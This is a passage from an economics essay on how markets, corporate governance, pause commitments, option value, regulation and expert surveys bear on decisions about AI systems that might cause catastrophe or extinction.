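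Investors seem to respond to AI progress, but nobody can yet infer a probability of catastrophe from their behavior or from share prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote largely from Chen's outline, suggests that people may buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI, because the shares would rise if a sudden advance cut their income. In the paper's model, a 1 percent yearly chance of such an advance roughly doubles the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares compared with that of other shares. Fear of AI could therefore bring AI companies more capital. Fear of extinction narrows the valuation gap, because shares can't insure anyone against extinction.

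### A house in the year 2126

One possible reason for the market's weakness is that investors care only about the near future. Very long leases offer a test. In Britain and Singapore, a buyer can often choose between a freehold, which lasts for ever, and a leasehold, which lasts for a fixed period of 99 to 999 years. The difference in price is what buyers pay today for the use of the property after the lease ends.

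Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of similar properties with different lengths of lease. Leases of 100 years sold for 10 to 15 percent less than freeholds, and leases of 125 to 150 years for 5 to 8 percent less. Leases of more than 700 years cost the same as freeholds. In a simple model with a constant discount rate, the proportional discount on a lease of $T$ years is

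$$e^{-(r-g)T}$$

where $r$ is now the discount rate for housing and $g$ is the growth rate of rents. With a discount rate of 6.5 percent and rent growth of 2 percent, everything after the first hundred years should be worth about 1 percent of the price, or £5,500 for a £500,000 house. Buyers actually paid £50,000 to £75,000. Giglio and colleagues concluded that buyers discounted income more than a century away by less than 2.6 percent a year.

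Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British part of the study with public records and found the same basic pattern. But the pattern disappeared when they compared properties in the same building or allowed for the original length of the lease. The discount may therefore reflect differences between buildings or contracts rather than the value that buyers put on the distant future.

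Even the original result is weak evidence about how markets weigh extinction. A buyer does not have to care about anyone living in 2126, because she can sell the house to someone who will sell it to someone else. A low discount rate also does not show that buyers thought the world was safe. The rate includes any allowance they made for extinction, but a hazard of 2.6 percent a year would still mean a 93 percent chance of extinction within a century. The leases suggest that markets can give weight to the distant future when people can own a piece of it, but the survival of the species has no owner.

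### Investors who own everything

Many shareholders own a little of almost every large company, often through index funds. Even if they care only about money, they should want each company to count the harm it does to the others. If a chemical company saves $1 million by polluting a river but costs fisheries and water companies $3 million, someone who owns an equal share of each loses money. Robert Hansen and John Lott made this argument in 1996, and legal scholars have since applied it to climate change.

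The owners of the $1 trillion firm would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.8 percent from the $50 billion launch if they owned nothing else. If they also owned every other company in the market, worth $100 trillion in total, their limit would fall to about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. That is almost a hundred times stricter. It is still 34 times the risk that $50 billion would justify for Americans as a whole, because shares are worth much less than the lives of the people who own them, and most people own few or none.

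Diversified owners also count benefits to the other companies they own. If the launch raised the value of the rest of their portfolio by just 1 percent, they would gain another $1 trillion and accept a risk of about 1 percent. They therefore have a strong reason to support a technology expected to make every business more productive.

Common ownership might do more to slow a race. A fund that owned both identical firms in the earlier example would expect to gain $48 billion and lose $80 billion from a launch with a 4 percent risk, so it would want neither firm to launch. But to stop them it would need enough votes in both firms, and competition authorities might object if a shared owner told rivals to slow down.

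Shareholders can sometimes change a company's leadership. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of the largest index-fund managers, though it owned only about 0.02 percent of the company. The fund argued that ExxonMobil was badly prepared for a move away from oil. Two years later the company agreed to buy another oil producer for about $60 billion. A new board may take a risk more seriously and still decide that the existing business is profitable.

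### Profit or welfare?

Shareholders may care about avoiding harm as well as making money. Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and let their owners give it to good causes if they wished. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if the owners can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. One of their examples is a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines. An owner worried about mass shootings may do more good by stopping the sales than by giving her share of the profit to a gun control campaign.

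Hart and Zingales's argument fits extinction better than almost any other harm, because no donation could undo it. They propose that shareholders vote on such questions. Suppose a woman owns a millionth of the firm and would receive $50,000 from the launch. If the launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, it causes 800,000 expected deaths. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote against the launch even if she valued a stranger's life at only ten cents, because she would then value the expected loss of life at $80,000.

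A shareholder who would vote against a dangerous launch may still sell her shares to a bidder who plans to go ahead with it, if he offers a high price. Her few shares will not determine whether he succeeds, so she may as well take the money. If everyone reasons this way, he gets the firm. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". Refusing to invest has a related weakness. When worried investors sell, they sell to people who are less worried, so the shareholders as a group become less likely to vote for caution.

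Shareholders can use their votes to restrain a dangerous project only if they understand the risk and have enough voting power. A shareholder who cares about other people will still vote for a launch if she thinks the danger is imaginary. Founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes, and a company may never hold a vote on its research.

### Who can tell the directors to stop?

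Founders can also write a purpose other than profit into a company's legal structure. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a public-benefit corporation must state a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

This gives directors a defence if they give up profit for safety, but it rarely forces them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, so the bystanders at risk cannot. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

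OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary to raise money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and left the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that legal control gives a board little power if the staff can take their knowledge to another company, although the dispute was not over a decision to stop a dangerous project.

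In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The restructuring it completed that October made the business a public-benefit corporation with no caps on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, whereas Delaware's ordinary rule has directors balance shareholders' profits against other interests. However, almost the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

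Anthropic, also a public-benefit corporation, has a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its directors. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune's report on its share structure describes the arrangement. The trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. The seven founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost all matters other than electing those directors. They can give away their wealth without losing that vote, which lasts until the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

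Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but also prevents diversified or worried shareholders from slowing it down. Restraint depends on the trustees, directors and founders. The trustees have less to gain from a risky launch than ordinary owners do, and they can replace directors who ignore the danger. But amendments can change the trust's powers, and trustees who stopped a project would face the same problem as OpenAI's board if staff and customers left.

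### A promise to pause

A company can also promise in advance to stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project with similar values, and to help it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Anthropic committed in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards, whatever other companies did.

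In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

On 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement says Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted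 more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic's argument for continuing development is strongest if the company is much more careful than its rivals and its research also makes their systems safer. In Gan's model, where the three labs are equally careful, one lab's restraint still lowers the risk, though by much less than a rule for all three would. Stopping might do more harm than good only if a company lost enough safety research or influence to outweigh that reduction in risk. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company would lose that much, and any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument.

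The critics are right that the old promise had value because it did not depend on what others did. But Anthropic could cancel it, and did when it decided that the promise no longer made sense. A promise that only the company can enforce will restrain it least when stopping is most expensive. An irrevocable promise would fix this, but the company would then have to stop even if a more reckless rival took its place.

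A company could instead promise to stop if its main rivals also stop, and let an outside body decide whether they have. The company gives up little while its rivals refuse, so it has less reason to abandon the promise. The rivals also have something to gain by accepting. But if even one of them refuses, nobody has to stop, and a company's trustees and shareholders cannot make another company agree.

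## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible step?

Even if every developer agreed to stop, people would have to go without the technology during the pause. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to make the technology safer or learns something that changes the decision. Economists first worked out the value of such learning for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and building on it, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Flooding a valley for a reservoir destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting a year leaves both options open. If people expect to learn more about the wilderness's value, preserving it for now has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out.

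This extra amount is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from a related idea about people's dislike of risk.

### An example with two periods

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. With a probability of 0.2 it proves harmful, and then it costs 60 in the second period instead. Nobody can withdraw it after adopting it. Adopting it now has an expected value of

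$$10+0.8\times 10-0.2\times 60=10+8-12=6$$

Under an ordinary appraisal, society would adopt the technology because its expected value of 6 is positive. But suppose one period of research would show whether it is harmful. Society could then wait and adopt it only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 12, so it is better by 2.

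Waiting is better than adopting now whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 6, or about 17 percent, even though adopting now has a positive expected value as long as that chance is below 2 in 7, or about 29 percent. If society could withdraw the technology as soon as it discovered the harm, adopting now would be worth 18, and there would be no reason to wait.

Waiting must also help resolve the uncertainty. Otherwise, as the OECD explains, delay gains nothing. In the example, research would have to detect more than five-sixths of harmful technologies to justify the wait.

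A firm that bears a share $s$ of the harm expects $18-12s$ from adopting now and 8 from waiting, so it waits only if it bears more than five-sixths of the harm. If it bears half, it expects 12 from adopting now. The $1 trillion firm in the launch example would lose only 0.03 percent of what Americans would lose, so it has almost no reason to wait for information. Competition further weakens the incentive to wait. Even a firm that bore the whole harm would adopt at once if waiting carried more than a one-in-four chance of losing the market.

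### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Society can also adopt a technology in some places before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses, the sectors that can switch back do so, while the rest continue to suffer the damage. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

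If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

$Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, where $\mu$ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes a disaster, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The amount in brackets is what a sector that cannot switch back loses forever, which is the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. $\delta$ is the damage per unit of new output, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the two growth rates.

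Because $\mu$ falls over time, the sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance that the technology is dangerous, an average of 20 years before a dangerous technology causes a disaster, and an even chance of being stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

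This odd result has two causes. First, the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times. Second, most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

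If a technology grows faster, its adoption should start earlier but then spread more slowly. With the same figures, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one. But after 40 years, the faster-growing technology should have reached only 30 percent of sectors, compared with about 78 percent for the slower one.

The result holds only if the damage exceeds the benefits in every sector. Where it doesn't, faster growth can be a reason to adopt sooner. The growth rate must also stay below the discount rate, so the result doesn't cover the 30 percent growth that some economists consider possible with advanced AI. The disaster in the model is a lasting loss that society survives, so the model doesn't cover extinction. The most important assumption for policy is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little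 they use the technology.

In this model, firms that bear only part of the damage switch too early. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order, because a harmful use can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but good for social media companies. Taxing each sector separately, at a rate equal to the expected damage its firms do not bear, would correct both problems. If firms in the most dangerous sector bore 45 percent of the damage, the initial tax would take about 99 percent of the sector's output, close to a ban. A single rate for all sectors cannot correct the order when the most harmful uses are the most attractive to firms. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe.

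### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms appear only after many people have adopted a technology. Researchers can test how a social media algorithm affects a few hundred volunteers, but not how a society changes when everyone uses it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) therefore assumes that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. In its two-period model, people are more likely to discover that a technology is harmful if more of them adopt it in the first period, so delaying adoption also delays the discovery.

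The table applies his model to a technology that yields 10 per period if it is safe and loses 60 per period if it is harmful. It shows how widely society should adopt the technology in the first period. The last column assumes that laboratory tests establish whether the technology is safe before the second period.

| Chance of harm | Nobody learns anything | People learn from use, reversible | People learn from use, irreversible | People learn from tests, irreversible |
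|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a 15 percent risk, the technology loses 0.5 on average in the first period. If society can withdraw it, that loss is worth accepting to find out whether the technology is safe, because a safe one will yield 10 in the second period. If nobody can withdraw it, society should adopt it across about half the economy. This gives society a 47 percent chance of discovering the harm if the technology is harmful, and limits the damage that people will be stuck with. At a 12 percent risk, the possibility of learning is instead a reason to hold back some of an irreversible technology that society would otherwise have adopted everywhere.

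Gans concludes that a pause is not necessarily the cautious choice. His argument is strongest for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, because people can notice and survive them. Nobody can learn from an extinction, but using a technology might reveal smaller failures with the same cause. The break-in over which California is suing OpenAI may be one such failure. If these failures reliably come first, some use of a dangerous technology is informative. If the first clear sign is the catastrophe itself, people can learn only from tests and from research that doesn't require deploying the technology.

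Gans also assumes a single decision-maker. In reality, a country that adopts a technology early takes the risk while others learn from its experience, so each has a reason to let the others go first. He adds that information is of little use if there is no alternative to switch to, and recommends public funding for designs that the market neglects.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

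*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm can learn by scaling up, which may lock in harm, or by staying at the current scale, which is safer but postpones the benefits. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how far the firm's interests differ from the public's.

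The proposed solution is a limit on how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information, and sets that path as the limit. It adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays within the limit, and it can go as slowly as it likes.

The cap works because the firm is more willing to gamble than the public. Suppose both gain 10 from success, but the public loses 60 from failure and the firm loses only 30. The public should go ahead if the risk of failure is below 1 in 7, or about 14 percent, while the firm will want to go ahead at any risk below 25 percent. If the firm's private tests show a risk of 30 percent, it will stop on its own, and the public will be better off. If they show 20 percent, the firm will want to continue, but the cap keeps it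 from going further than the regulator would have gone without the tests. The firm's extra knowledge can therefore help the public but cannot leave it worse off than under direct control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. That matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or slow down to influence the new rules. The results still hold if researchers use the extra time to make the technology safer.

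The proofs assume one firm with no rivals, and a regulator that can observe how advanced the technology is and stop the firm from exceeding the cap. They also assume that the firm, like the public, wants success and fears failure. A firm that bore most of the harm and received few of the benefits would be too cautious, and a cap could not speed it up. The guarantee does not cover the regulator's own mistakes, and a badly wrong initial estimate of the risk would make the cap badly wrong too.

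Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the limits should be or who should set them. In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems seemed premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. The break-in at the centre of California's lawsuit happened in July 2026.

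### How far apart are the experts?

All these calculations need a probability, and experts disagree enormously about the one for AI. In the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites, 1,321 people answered one version of the extinction question. Their median answer was 5 percent, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

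The gap between the median and the mean matters because expected harm is proportional to probability. A planner who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean, which a minority of very worried researchers raises to about three times the median. In the first two-period example, a 5 percent risk clearly favors adopting now, while 16.2 percent is just below the point where waiting becomes better. To include lesser disasters, Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median of about 10 percent from an earlier survey, which gave them their 20 percent. If they had started from 5 percent, full adoption of the slower-growing technology would take about 24 years instead of a little over 40.

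Some researchers doubt that the answers mean much. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be capable of or when. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who attended a public event at Harvard had answered a similar question beforehand, and their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend.

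*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, was 70 percent. Both figures are for disasters from which society would recover. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

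Some people close to the technology have become more worried. In September 2026, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). That month, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Insiders may have better information than the researchers who answered the earlier survey, but two warnings are too few to establish what insiders think on average.

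Disagreement this wide justifies waiting only if the time would produce evidence that could change people's minds. A year of tests might settle whether current systems deceive their users, but it might do much less to settle arguments about systems that nobody has built.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

An event that has never happened has no past frequency from which to estimate its probability. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With limited data, people are unsure how widely outcomes can vary, so they have to allow for a much wider range than they have seen. This produces a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

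The poorer people become, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. Suppose each halving of society's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable but is half as likely as the halving before it. Each halving then adds twice as much as the last to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, so the total has no limit. If each halving were only an eighth as likely as the one before, it would add half as much as the last, and the total would be finite. Under the assumptions of what Weitzman called the dismal theorem, a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth an unlimited sacrifice today.

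William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. But people accept small risks of death for modest sums, which they would not do if they thought death infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a fat-tailed risk does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin-tailed one.

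Weitzman suggested a limit based on the value of a statistical life rather than unlimited spending, but how much to spend then depends heavily on that limit and on the probabilities of outcomes that nobody has observed. For extinction, the survival formula already implies a limit, since the loss comes to 67 years of present welfare at a 1.5 percent discount rate. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh a small enough chance of extinction. Weitzman's argument is still a good reason to keep the worst cases in a calculation even when the data on them are poor, since they may account for most of the expected loss.

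### A narrower precautionary principle

Some lawyers and environmentalists would avoid the calculation by adopting a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may introduce a technology until they have shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle cannot guide anyone, because there are risks on every side. Applied consistently, it would forbid a regulator to approve a new drug, because of the side effects, and also to keep the drug off the market, because patients would remain exposed to the disease.

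In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defends two narrower principles. The first is that society should be willing to pay something to keep its options open when a harm is irreversible, for the reason Arrow and Fisher gave. He recognises that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, even a wasted afternoon, so he applies this principle only to serious harms. The second is that society should take a potential catastrophe seriously even when its probability is low, and count its full expected cost.

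If nobody can assign any probabilities, Sunstein thinks it may make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin. In the first two-period example, the worst outcome is 0 for waiting and 10 − 60 = −50 for adopting now, so waiting is the maximin choice. That would be true even if the chance of harm were one in a billion, when adopting now has an expected value of almost 20. The rule is therefore reasonable only when people have no idea of the probability and the precaution does not give up too much. A regulator who is confident that the risk is between 1 and 10 percent can do better by adopting now, because waiting becomes the better choice only when the risk is above 1 in 6.

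### What if precaution is irreversible too?

Precautions can also cause irreversible losses, an objection Sunstein raises to his own principle. A country that replaces its coal plants cannot recover the money if global warming turns out to be mild. A patient who dies while a regulator studies a treatment does not benefit when the regulator approves it.

Suppose that in the first two-period example there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster during the wait, with a loss of 60, which the technology would have prevented. The value of waiting falls from 8 to 5, so adopting now, at 6, becomes the better choice. An irreversible harm on one side is therefore not enough to decide whether to wait, and the expected losses from delay must be estimated too.

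The losses from a delay usually build up over time, and people can end the delay when the evidence changes, but after an extinction nobody is left to change course. This difference is a stronger argument for a temporary pause than for a permanent ban. The argument is weaker if the pause is hard to lift or if the people who know how to develop the technology move on to other work.

A delay might increase the risk of extinction if the technology would have protected people from something else. The added risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is small. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall infer from how long our species has survived that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. A ten-year delay would therefore expose humanity to a natural extinction risk of at most about 1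 in 8,700. If ten years of safety research reduced a technology's own extinction risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, that reduction of 1 in 1,000 would be almost nine times as large.

Past survival gives no such reassurance about engineered pandemics, because they are a new danger. If a ten-year delay also held back the vaccines and detection systems that would stop one, it could raise the overall risk of extinction.

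## What does holding back a technology cost?

A pause that delays a vaccine is an extreme example of a common kind of loss. When a useful product stays off the market, its buyers usually lose more than its maker does, because competition would soon have lowered the price and given them most of the product's value. The firm doesn't count this benefit to buyers, just as it doesn't count the risk to bystanders, so holding back a technology can cause a large loss that no company would complain about.

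### Who keeps the value of an invention?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus, the climate economist who replied to Weitzman, estimated the innovators' share for American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. If innovators kept all the savings from better methods, profits would rise along with productivity, whereas if they kept none, prices would fall as fast as costs and profits would stay at their normal level.

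Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits above a normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the value of an innovation, and that rivals erode these profits by about a fifth each year. Over the life of the innovation, innovators keep about 2.2 percent of its value.

This share is an average for an economy, and a company with strong patents may keep far more. Nordhaus also counts all productivity growth as innovation, including university advances that were never meant to make a profit, which makes the firms' share look too small. Productivity statistics miss some benefits of new products, which has the opposite effect.

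### The $50 billion launch again

If the $50 billion the firm expects from its launch is 2.2 percent of the total benefit, society gains about $2.3 trillion. Americans should then accept a risk of universal death of up to 0.07 percent, or about 1 in 1,500, instead of 0.0015 percent. The firm would still accept 4.8 percent, about 70 times as much. If each foreigner's life counts for a tenth of an American's, as before, the acceptable risk falls to 0.02 percent.

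Counting the uncaptured benefit does reverse the decision on whether to launch for risks between 0.0015 and 0.07 percent. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the Pigouvian tax of $340 billion would make the firm cancel a launch worth $2.3 trillion. A government that charges firms for the harm without paying them for the uncaptured benefit can stop good projects as well as bad ones.

Whether a firm is too bold or too timid depends on two shares. Let $k$ be the share of the benefit that it keeps and $s$ the share of the harm that it bears. If $B$ is the expected benefit to society and $H$ the expected harm, the firm goes ahead when

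$$kB>sH$$

Society should go ahead when $B>H$, so the firm is too bold if $k>s$ and too timid if $k<s$. In the launch example, $k$ is 2.2 percent and $s$ is 0.03 percent, and the firm would proceed even if the expected harm were 75 times the expected benefit.

For smaller harms, the firm can instead be too cautious. Suppose courts made the $1 trillion firm pay for all the damage it caused, up to everything it owned. Its share of the harm would equal its share of the benefit for a disaster costing about $45 trillion, the equivalent of 4.5 million deaths at $10 million each. For smaller disasters, the firm would bear a larger share of the harm than it received of the benefit, so it would turn down some worthwhile projects. If the victims cannot sue, the firm is likely to be too bold whatever the size of the harm.

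### Drugs that arrive late

Medicines offer the best evidence on the cost of delay. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs then fell by more than half. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman compared that number with the number expected from earlier trends and blamed the law for the shortfall. He judged that the law's benefits were small because buyers had wasted little on useless drugs before 1962. He estimated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their medicines.

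Other evidence weakens both parts of Peltzman's argument. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no equally strict law. So something besides the American law was making discovery harder. A federal review of 3,443 products approved before 1962 found that 1,051 did not work as claimed, so buyers may have wasted more than he thought.

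People can still die because a drug is approved late. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

A later change in the law allowed economists to count both kinds of error. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers and decide sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the faster access and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Also in 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. This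 suggests that haste did some harm, though it does not show that the harm outweighed the gain.

These studies are a good reason to count the people who go untreated because of a delay. They are less useful for deciding how long to delay a technology that might cause a catastrophe, because they concern drugs. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and researchers can compare the number of patients it harmed with the number it saved.

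The average value of past inventions may also be a poor guide to dangerous new ones. Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation in New Things Under the Sun, gives several reasons why technology has mostly done good. People usually invent things that they or their customers want. Difficult inventions need many skilled people, and someone with murderous aims cannot recruit them openly. Better technology also helps the authorities catch such a person. Clancy worries that AI could remove the need for recruits by giving one disturbed person of moderate wealth the expertise to make a biological weapon.

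### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Advanced AI might also make the whole economy grow faster for decades, a far larger benefit than $2.3 trillion. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for it. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. It should go on using the AI as long as

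$$\delta\,v(c)\leq g$$

Here $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth rate, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An average American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so $v(c)$ starts at about 6. The extinction risk from another year of AI is then equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10 percent. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so $v(c)$ rises, and they should stop using AI once it reaches 10.

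How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under an assumption called log utility, each doubling of consumption halves the value of another dollar, so every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer, and accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If each doubling instead cuts the value of another dollar by three-quarters, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start using the AI under either assumption.

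In the more cautious case, wellbeing has an upper limit, and on Jones's figures an average American today has already reached six-sevenths of that limit. Even infinite wealth could raise her current wellbeing by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain anyway.

Jones also considers a risk that society takes only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that society should accept.

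| Value of another dollar when consumption doubles | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by about half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls by three-quarters | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls by seven-eighths | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, a longer life justifies far more risk than any amount of money. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and a 1 percent death rate has the effect of another percentage point of discounting. Halving the death rate raises the discounted value of survival from 50 years to about 67. A 25 percent chance of losing those 67 years leaves an average of 50, so society would break even at that risk without any gain in consumption.

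In this model, everyone alive counts, and everyone born later counts at a discount. Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. In the middle row, with infinite consumption but no change in the death rate, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because a great many future people would live longer too.

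Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think it is worse, and their view would lower every limit in the table. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make the AI safer. The averages hide a conflict between rich and poor, since very poor people have more to gain from extra consumption and might accept gambles that rich people would refuse.

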